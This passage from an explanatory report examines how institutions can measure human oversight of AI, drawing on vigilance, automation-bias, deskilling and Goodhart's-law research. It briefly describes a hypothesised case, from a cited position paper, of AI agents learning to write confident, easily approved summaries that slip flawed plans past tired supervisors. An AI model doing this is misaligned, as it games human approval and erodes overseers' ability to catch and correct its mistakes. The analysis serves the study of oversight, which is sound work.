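The Baker panel recommended that BP develop both leading and lagging indicators of process safety, and that the industry agree on a common set. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, published a standard with four tiers of indicators. The first tier counts the more serious releases, the second counts less serious ones, the third counts events that test a plant's safety systems, and the fourth covers routine discipline such as completing inspections on time. The idea is that problems in the lower tiers will appear before a disaster.

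This is plausible, but nobody appears to have shown that the indicators predict major accidents. Rodriguez (2011), in *Impact of BP Baker Report*, asked industry insiders how the panel's report had affected safety in their organisations. Such a study can show whether companies changed their practices, but not whether the new indicators predict anything. In *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011), Kongsvik and colleagues found that Norwegian offshore installations where staff rated the safety climate worse tended to have more leaks. Leaks are closer to a disaster than survey answers are, but most leaks do not lead to one.

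Major accidents are so rare that it may be impossible to prove an indicator predicts them. Suppose a country has 150 refineries, with an average 1 in 200 chance of a major accident at each one every year, and an indicator divides them into two equal groups. If the worse group has twice the risk of the better one, researchers would need about 68 accidents for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 0.75 accidents a year, that would take about 90 years, by which time the refineries would have changed greatly.

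BP's other refineries also show why Texas City's figures are easier to interpret in hindsight. In 2005 the Toledo refinery in Ohio had 99 leaks, more than five times as many as any of the other three. In the panel's survey, 54% of Toledo's operators disagreed that management put a high priority on process safety in practice, compared with 29% at Texas City. Toledo did have a fatal release and fire, which the CSB's *Investigation Digest* mentions among its lessons, but not until 2022, and a warning 17 years in advance could hardly have helped managers decide when to act.

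Good figures can also be wrong. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington State reported no overdue inspections in any year from 2000 to 2004, but the Baker panel's consultants found several vessels and many pipes overdue. A refinery that keeps poor track of its inspections may look better than one that records every delay. (Whether people also distort such figures on purpose is a separate problem.)

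The case for these indicators therefore rests mostly on how accidents happen. An untested relief valve may fail to open, so a plant that relies on it is less safe, even if no one ever confirms this with statistics. The panel itself cautions that leading indicators are "not absolutely predictive", since equipment can fail soon after an inspection.

Measures of human oversight should be easier to validate, because ordinary AI errors are far more common than refinery explosions. An office can check whether teams that catch fewer planted errors also miss more real ones, much as the airport compared its screeners' scores with covert tests. This would test the most important step, whether a reviewer who is shown a mistake will stop it, but it would not prove that the measure predicts rare disasters.

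### When it is safe to wait for the results

Even an institution that can measure its results and learns them quickly can use them as its main warning system only if failures are common and it can tolerate the harm that occurs before the alarm. It can estimate that harm by multiplying the extra failures per month by the number of months a control chart would take to detect the increase. For a retailer, the harm may be a few weeks of badly chosen prices. For a benefits office, it may be several hundred wrong refusals, which the office can reverse with back pay, although some claimants may lose their homes first.

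The institution should then add the time it needs to restore human control. If an alarm comes after one month and retraining reviewers takes six more, the office will make extra errors for seven months, unless it can switch off the AI and decide claims by hand in the meantime. An institution whose staff have lost the skills to do this needs an earlier warning than one whose staff have kept them.

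Most institutions will need different measures for different failures. A software company can judge its AI agents' everyday code by how often it breaks, because developers will find out within days and can usually undo the change. But the company can learn almost nothing from that record about whether an engineer would stop a command that deletes the only copy of its customer data. It would have to test the engineer, or make sure that no single command can delete that data.

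## Does reliable automation weaken the people who supervise it?

In the benefits office, the reviewers' detection rate fell from 60% to 20% while the AI was improving. If reliable systems usually have this effect, an institution can't test its reviewers once and assume they will stay good. If the rate fell over a year by the same proportion each month, just under 9%, it would drop below 40% during the fifth month. An office that tested its reviewers every January would get a good result and then not discover the drop below 40% until more than seven months after it happened. If reviewers instead get worse only when they are overworked or badly trained, a good result should hold for as long as their working conditions don't get worse.

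It also matters whether reviewers lose attention or skill, because a rest or a warning from a manager can restore only the first.

### Attention can lapse within half an hour

During the Second World War, the British air force worried that radar operators searching for submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. People spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial once a second. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key each time. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

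This was a lapse of attention, since people don't forget in 30 minutes what a double jump looks like. It was also easy to reverse. People kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when Mackworth told them whether they had caught each jump.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested what happens when people watch a machine that does work for them, unlike Mackworth's pointer. In a simple flight simulation, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system corrected engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system corrected a constant share of faults for some participants and alternated between correcting 87.5% and about 56% for others.

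After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one. But when watching the engine was their only task, participants were very good at noticing failures, however reliable the system was. So they could evidently see the failures, but missed them when other tasks competed for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review likewise concluded that complacency occurs mainly when people are doing several things at once, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

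Most reviewers have other things to do, such as clearing a queue. Their systems may also fail much less often than the ones in these experiments. Even the best system in the 1993 study missed one fault in eight, whereas the AI in the benefits office was wrong on one claim in 100 in year two. Anthropic's trial of permission prompts is closer to office work, and its testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

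The psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling such people complacent. Someone who seldom checks a reliable system may be dividing her attention sensibly, and even a person who checks exactly as often as the risk justifies will miss some failures. On this view, researchers should compare how often people check with how often they should. The objection is a good one, but sensible habits become a problem if the system gets worse and people don't adjust, as in the benefits office.

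### Deferring to a machine that is wrong

People can also look at the right evidence and still follow the machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The researchers called the missed responses errors of omission. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, which is an error of commission.

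The design of an AI system affects which error reviewers are more likely to make. The benefits office's AI recommends a decision on every claim, so its reviewers are more likely to approve bad recommendations. If the AI only flagged suspicious claims, they might neglect the unflagged ones instead.

Expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions from AI, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

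| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the right suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. A comparison with radiologists who saw no suggestions would be fairer. Still, the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

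### Forty-eight doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

In the Dratsch experiment, the simulated AI made occasional mistakes. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a good system breaks down. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but during the study it correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

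Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half had to classify the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. Researchers call the second procedure a cognitive forcing technique because it forces people to think before they see the advice.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants agreed with it 42% of the time. They did not follow it blindly, since that would have given them a score of zero. But once the AI began to fail, they did worse with it than participants did before they saw its answers.

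Cognitive forcing, which made participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, didn't help. In the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though with 24 people in each group, chance could explain that gap. A clearer finding is that their first answers did not get significantly less accurate from one block to the next. They could still classify heart sounds as well as before, but they gave up correct answers because the faulty AI disagreed.

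They also seem to have blamed themselves, since their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

The failure was unusually fast and severe, and the blocks always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. They therefore can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from the effect of the AI's errors. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected the first answers too.

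The participants may have missed the breakdown partly because it was hard for one person to see. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, she'll disagree with it on an average of 3 recordings in 10 (7.5% where only she is right, plus 22.5% where only the AI is right). When its accuracy falls to 60%, she'll disagree with it on an average of 4.5 in 10. After ten recordings, no doctor could distinguish that increase from chance.

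A hospital could detect the change by pooling its doctors' first answers. If 24 such doctors each recorded a first answer for ten different patients, disagreements with the AI would rise from about 72 in 240 to about 108, which is very unlikely to be chance. The hospital would then need specialists to find out whether the AI or the doctors had got worse. Asking people to answer first may therefore be worth the time as a way to monitor the system, even if it doesn't stop them from changing their answers.

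### Why supervisors may lose their skills

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument that automation weakens operators' skills. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but still leave people to take over when something unforeseen happens. People keep their skills by using them, and automation now does the routine work that let them do that. Operators are left with the abnormal situations, so they need more skill than before but have had less practice.

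Bainbridge also pointed out that early results could be misleading, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and were using skills that their successors would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the largest investment in training.

Her argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish which skills fade or how fast. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising an instrument failure. Pilots who let their minds wander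 while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks. If the same is true of office work, a benefits reviewer who has used the AI for years might still fill in the forms correctly but be slower to notice inconsistencies in a claimant's story.

### Polish doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence that AI reduces skill comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without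 it.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using a similar system. If so, the doctors' attention or searching habits had declined more than their knowledge.

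The patients may also have changed. These percentages depend on how many patients had adenomas as well as on how good doctors were at finding them, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. That freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know the reason for referral for more than a third of the patients who had colonoscopies without AI.

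The last row of the table shows that doctors found adenomas less often with AI in the second period than without it in the first. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised the rate by about a fifth. If it had the same effect here, doctors working without AI at their old standard would have found adenomas in about 21% of the new patients (25.3 / 1.2), slightly less than the 22.4% they did find. A change in patients could then explain the whole decline. If the AI made no difference while it was on, doctors at their old standard would have found adenomas in 25.3% of the new patients without it. A change in patients would then explain only about half of the decline, and exposure to AI could explain the rest.

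This calculation assumes that doctors searched just as carefully when the AI was on. If they were less careful with it on, exposure could explain more of the fall. The study can't show how much more, because every centre introduced the system at almost the same time and there was no comparison group without it. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, and part of those falls was probably a return to normal after a few unusually good months.

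### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 mm or larger.

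| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse without the AI afterward than before they had it. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but that gain almost disappears after adjusting for differences between doctors. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three less often.

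This is good evidence against a large, lasting loss, though a moderate one is still possible. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. AI didn't change what they found while they were using it, so they may have paid little attention to it, in which case they couldn't have become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they had been in the study for about two years on average, long enough for ordinary progress to hide a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

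The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that can plan to switch off its AI and give doctors time to readjust. It would be less reassuring for a hospital whose system fails without warning, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would still be used to working with AI.

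Research on doctors is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors and relied on existing records.

### Skills that people never acquire

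Bainbridge's worry about successors is easier to test, because researchers can watch people learn something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

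The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on a 27-point quiz. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), the ability a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI probably did better at this because they ran into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to fix them without an assistant.

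How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and were almost as fast. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. The groups were also tiny.

The study lasted about an hour, and the participants had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. It also measured skill that people failed to gain rather than skill they lost, so an engineer who already knows a tool well may lose nothing by letting AI use it for her. The result still has some relevance to experienced staff, because more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Anyone whose tools or rules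 change has to learn again, including the benefits reviewers in year three.

A team can therefore decline even if none of its members gets worse. Suppose the benefits office starts with 20 reviewers who catch 60% of errors, and four of them leave each year. Their replacements learn the job with the AI and catch only 30%. After three years the team has eight of its original members and 12 newcomers, and its detection rate has fallen to 42%. A manager who tested only long-serving staff would find nothing wrong. To detect the decline, the office has to compare people who learned the work before the AI arrived with those who learned it afterwards.

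### Does overseeing AI agents weaken the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) combine these concerns into a stronger claim. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities it requires.

In their account, an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval. The person supervising it gets tired of approving and starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes the automated tests. She does less of the underlying work, so she gradually loses the knowledge she would need to spot a mistake. As the agent becomes more capable, she has even less to do until something goes badly wrong.

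They add that poor oversight could make the agents themselves worse, because companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate them. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 plans are flawed. An alert supervisor might reject eight of the ten, but a tired one might reject only two. If the company treats approval as success, it will reward the agent for the eight flawed plans the tired supervisor approved. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make the supervisor's job harder.

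This position paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence supports some steps in its argument much better than others. Decades of experiments support the claims about lapses of attention and automation bias. The evidence for lasting damage to people's thinking is weaker and includes surveys, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Less brain activity during a task that AI has made easier doesn't show that a person can no longer do the task without AI. Most of these studies also concern people who used AI for their own work, rather than people who supervised agents.

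Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that experienced developers who oversee coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This is evidence that the developers took shortcuts, but to show that oversight itself degrades people, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and compare them with similar people who did the work by hand. The paper cites no study of agents that does this. The training loop is likewise a reasonable but untested prediction.

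The evidence from ordinary records is mixed. The fall in comments on code at AI developers fits the argument that reliable automation weakens supervisors, but the higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users does not. Airport screeners are a more direct counterexample. Their scores on false weapon images rose over four years of doing little but oversight, even if familiarity with the images explains part of the rise. However, the screeners found out immediately whether they had missed an image, as did Mackworth's more successful participants. Most people who approve an AI's work never find out whether they missed something, and this lack of feedback may be what weakens them as supervisors.

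Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that people must authorise an agent's actions as they happen, whereas a search engine returns pages for them to judge. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The heart-sound trial supports their point about speed, since most participants did not notice a collapse that happened over 40 recordings. But the trial lasted only one session, so it can't show what people would learn from working with unreliable systems for a year.

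### What keeps supervisors alert

Accountability can reduce supervisors' errors, depending on what they have to justify. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who had to justify something else, such as their speed, or nothing at all. In an earlier experiment, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, although those who felt responsible did check the automation more. Adding a second person did not reliably help either, as two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone. The benefits office therefore has reason to judge reviewers on accuracy before it pays for a second signature.

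A short return to manual work can restore attention. In a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1993 study, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that participants again became poor at noticing the automation's failures. The researchers then gave some of them manual control of the engine task for ten minutes midway through the experiment. After the automation resumed, these participants noticed significantly more failures than those who had never had control.

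It is less clear whether manual work also preserves skill over months. In the second period of the Polish study, the doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, far more manual practice than most institutions would schedule. If the decline there was real, this practice did not prevent it. The doctors may also have needed feedback on what they were missing. Nobody seems to have measured how much reactor operators' minimum shifts help preserve their skill. Manual work does at least give the institution a regular sample of unaided decisions to check.

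Variable reliability improved monitoring in the 1993 experiment, but an institution would be foolish to make its AI worse on purpose. Suppose the benefits office's AI alternated between 100 errors one month and 400 the next, and this kept reviewers at their year-one standard. The office would issue 139 wrong decisions in the good months and 256 in the bad ones, an average of 198 a month. It issued 100 a month in year two, when the AI was reliable and the reviewers were inattentive. Planted errors let reviewers see more mistakes without passing those mistakes on to claimants.

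People may check an automated system more carefully if they experience its failures during training than if they are only warned about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained two groups to use an automated system for diagnosing faults in a simulated life-support system. They told one group that the system could fail, and gave the other group some wrong diagnoses during training. The second group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider research that training and instructions cannot completely prevent automation bias.

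The evidence on making people judge a case before they see the AI's answer is mixed. Some experiments have found that it reduces overreliance, and Mitchell and colleagues include it among their remedies. But the heart-sound trial tested it directly with medically trained people and found no benefit. Schlicker and colleagues suggest it might still help preserve diagnostic skill, a benefit that a single session could not reveal. An institution that adopts the practice should probably add a rule for what happens next, such as sending a case to a second doctor when the first disagrees with the AI.

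Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to targets that reward volume, which are sensible and mostly cheap measures. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, so an institution that lets its staff choose between two designs may end up with the one that weakens oversight.

### Finding out what has declined

The benefits office can combine its existing tests to see which problem it faces. It could begin by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in their shifts. If it plants 97 errors in a month, and reviewers catch 30 of 49 in the first half of their shifts but only 15 of 48 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Forgetting the rules would not explain the drop, because the same reviewers applied them better earlier in their shifts.

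| What the office finds | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch planted errors early in a shift but not late | Attention | Breaks, rotation, fewer cases |
| They are right at first, then switch to the AI's wrong answer | Deference to the AI | Feedback on past switches, a second opinion on disagreements |
| They are wrong even without the AI and with plenty of time | Skill | Retraining, then regular manual work with feedback |
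| Long-serving staff do well and newcomers do badly | Newcomers never learned the work | A period of manual work before they use the AI |

Someone has to supervise the tests that staff take without AI. In the first pilot of their study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25%, and the researchers solved the problem by moving to a different recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. Staff who use AI all day may also use it in a test without thinking of it as cheating.

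How often the office should repeat the tests depends on whether it is measuring attention or skill. Attention can change within an hour, so the office should spread planted errors across every week and every part of the day. Skill probably changes over months, though the research doesn't yet support a precise figure. If the office's detection rate fell by 9% a month, as in the example at the start, testing every three months would first reveal the drop when the rate was about 46%, before most of the decline had happened. The office should also test again soon after the supplier improves the AI, because reviewers then start to see fewer mistakes.

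## Can a measure of oversight survive becoming a target?

An office that tests its reviewers every few months will soon have a detection rate to put in its annual report, and somebody will probably set a target for it. Reviewers and their managers will then benefit from a higher rate whether or not the reviewing improves. Sceptics conclude that measuring oversight is self-defeating. If they are right, the tests would give the benefits office false reassurance, and it might be safer without a figure.

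### Goodhart, Campbell and Power

In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of how the law got its name, he describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited evidence. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a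 target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. He wrote that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that it will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, and staff held quick, ineffective interviews. When managers instead counted the people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on those who were easiest to place. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

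Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explains why auditing the figures may not help. An auditor can't repeat all the work of a hospital or a university, so she checks whether it has procedures for controlling quality and documents showing that staff follow them. The organisation then gets better at producing documents, and the audit can certify its procedures without anyone having examined the treatment or the teaching. In The Independent in 1994, Power accepted that rigorous audits are necessary to prevent fraud and waste, but complained that a narrow kind of audit had displaced more local, face-to-face forms of accountability.

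These arguments seem especially strong against measures of human oversight. An institution wants its reviewers to exercise judgement, but it can observe only traces of it, such as clicks, time spent and test answers. The people who produce these traces know much more about them than the people who read the reports. Hardly anyone inside the institution gains by showing that a flattering figure is misleading, because the figure makes reviewers look alert and managers look responsible. Goodhart points out that authorities who set a target often want to claim success, so they may tolerate manipulation they notice.

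### Four ways a measure can fail

A measure can also fail without anyone cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

Anyone who selects people by an imperfect measure also selects for luck. With only five planted errors each, one or two of the benefits office's 20 reviewers could look outstanding by chance, and one or two could look negligent. If the manager gives the hardest claims to those who look outstanding, she will find that they are not as good as their scores suggested. More data reduces this problem, but no inexact measure avoids it completely.

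**Changed conditions.** A relationship that holds in the normal range may not hold at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, reviewers who spend ten minutes on a claim may catch more errors than those who spend two, but those who spend an hour may not catch more than those who spend ten minutes.

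A manager may make a **causal error**, mistaking a sign of good work for its cause. Careful reviewers comment more on code because they have read it, but a rule requiring more comments will produce them without necessarily getting reviewers to read the code. Texas City's injury rate had the same weakness.

People may deliberately game the measure because their goals differ from those of whoever set it. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category, along with the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

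Pursuing a flawed measure may only waste effort, or it may do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that which of these happens depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such differences are relatively common, maximizing the measure is more likely to be counterproductive.

### A quota for overrides

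An override quota could have either effect. In year two, the benefits office's reviewers overrode only 0.4% of recommendations and caught 20 of the AI's 100 errors. Suppose management decides this is too passive and demands an override rate of 5%, or 500 overrides a month.

If the reviewers still catch only 20 errors, the other 480 overrides reject correct recommendations. The office also misses 80 errors, so it makes 560 wrong decisions a month, compared with 100 before the quota.

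Perhaps the reviewers respond more sensibly and object whenever they have slight doubts. If they can still tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as before, the signal detection formulas imply that they would catch about 63 errors and reject 437 correct recommendations. With the 37 errors they miss, that makes 474 wrong decisions. Even perfect reviewers would make 400, because the quota requires 500 overrides and the AI makes only 100 errors.

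| Per month, in year two | No quota | Quota, same errors caught | Quota, reviewers object more readily | Quota, perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 20 | 20 | 63 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 20 | 480 | 437 | 400 |
| Final errors | 100 | 560 | 474 | 400 |

The third case would be the hardest to recognise as a failure, because the override rate has reached its target and the detection rate has tripled. Yet the office is issuing almost five times as many wrong decisions, which a manager would discover only by counting false overrides.

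The reviewers could also meet the quota by faking overrides, which would do claimants little harm. If the software counts any alteration as an override, they could change a payment date on 460 claims and then change it back. The log would contain 500 overrides, but the quota would be useless because the office would still make 100 errors.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

England's National Health Service (NHS) tested targets on a much larger scale. From 2001 the government published annual ratings of NHS organisations, known as trusts, from zero to three stars. Chief executives of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs, and six of the first 12 did.

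*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) examines the target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The ratings that covered ambulance trusts from 2002 gave this target much more weight than the one for less urgent calls, which allowed 14 minutes in urban areas and 19 in rural ones.

| English ambulance trusts that met the standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
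|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

There were 32 trusts in the first year and 31 after that. Wales had the same eight-minute target but did not rank its services. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% of calls and then to 60%, and the service missed both. In Scotland, ambulances also reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time.

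Some of the English improvement was false. Inspectors plotted how many calls each trust had answered at each response time. In accurate records the number falls fairly smoothly as response time increases, but some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it. In about a third of trusts, staff had apparently "corrected" the times. Inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's figure by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so most of the reported gain seems to have been real.

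It is less clear how much patients benefited. Trusts decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. An ambulance that arrived after eight minutes and one second also counted as a failure, even if the crew saved the patient. The ratings didn't include survival, so nobody could use them to check whether faster responses were saving lives.

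### Waiting in emergency departments

Hospitals had to treat and discharge or admit emergency patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who spent longer than that in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were using these departments. The national auditor found evidence that shorter waits had made patients more satisfied.

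In 2004–05, the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been in and out that quickly. Some may have misremembered. Still, the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waiting times did improve, though probably by less than the official figures showed.

Hospitals improved the official figure in several ways. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other patients needed. At one hospital, managers met a target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

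LSE quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the English regime reduced waiting times. That seems right, and it contradicts the simplest version of Goodhart's law, because the targets kept producing real improvements while people gamed them. But no one could tell from the figures alone how much of the improvement was real. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood point out that neither the government nor the public can tell whether a hospital that meets its targets is doing well at everything, neglecting whatever has no target, meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or falsifying its data.

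### Mid Staffordshire

While the Mid Staffordshire trust pursued approved goals between 2005 and 2009, many patients at its hospital in Stafford went without adequate food, water, pain relief or help with washing. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis reported in 2013 that the trust had put waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and "foundation" status, which would give it more independence, ahead of acceptable care. An emergency department nurse told Francis that staff had been under pressure to falsify waiting times.

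The regulator granted the trust foundation status in February 2008, while patients were still suffering. It had concentrated on the trust's finances and governance, much as one would expect from Power's argument.

However, statistics also helped to expose the trust. Its death rates were higher than expected, and although managers blamed the way staff recorded diagnoses, another regulator began an investigation in the spring of 2008. The death rates were useful because the regulator treated them as a reason to investigate. According to National Health Executive, a report by Dr Foster, a company that analyses hospital data, credits such data with helping to identify the failings at Mid Staffordshire. The report also warns that an obsession with targets encourages hospitals to hide problems. Dr Foster has an interest in the value of its data, but both points fit what happened.

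### How people would game measures of oversight

Minimum review times would be the easiest to game. If the benefits office required ten minutes per claim, a reviewer could open four files at once and answer her email while she waited. Managers could look for a spike in reviews finished just after ten minutes, as the inspectors did with ambulances, but the reviewer could easily vary her times. A minimum would have prevented Cigna's doctors from signing denials in 1.2 seconds each, but it could not have made them read the claims.

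Honest compliance with a minimum review time could also make reviewing worse. Suppose a reviewer has 250 minutes a day to read 25 claims. She spends five minutes on each of 20 easy claims and 30 minutes on each of 5 hard ones. A minimum of ten minutes per claim would fill her day and leave only ten minutes for each hard claim. Bevan and Hood describe a similar effect in which performance moves towards a target, partly because those who were exceeding it can relax.

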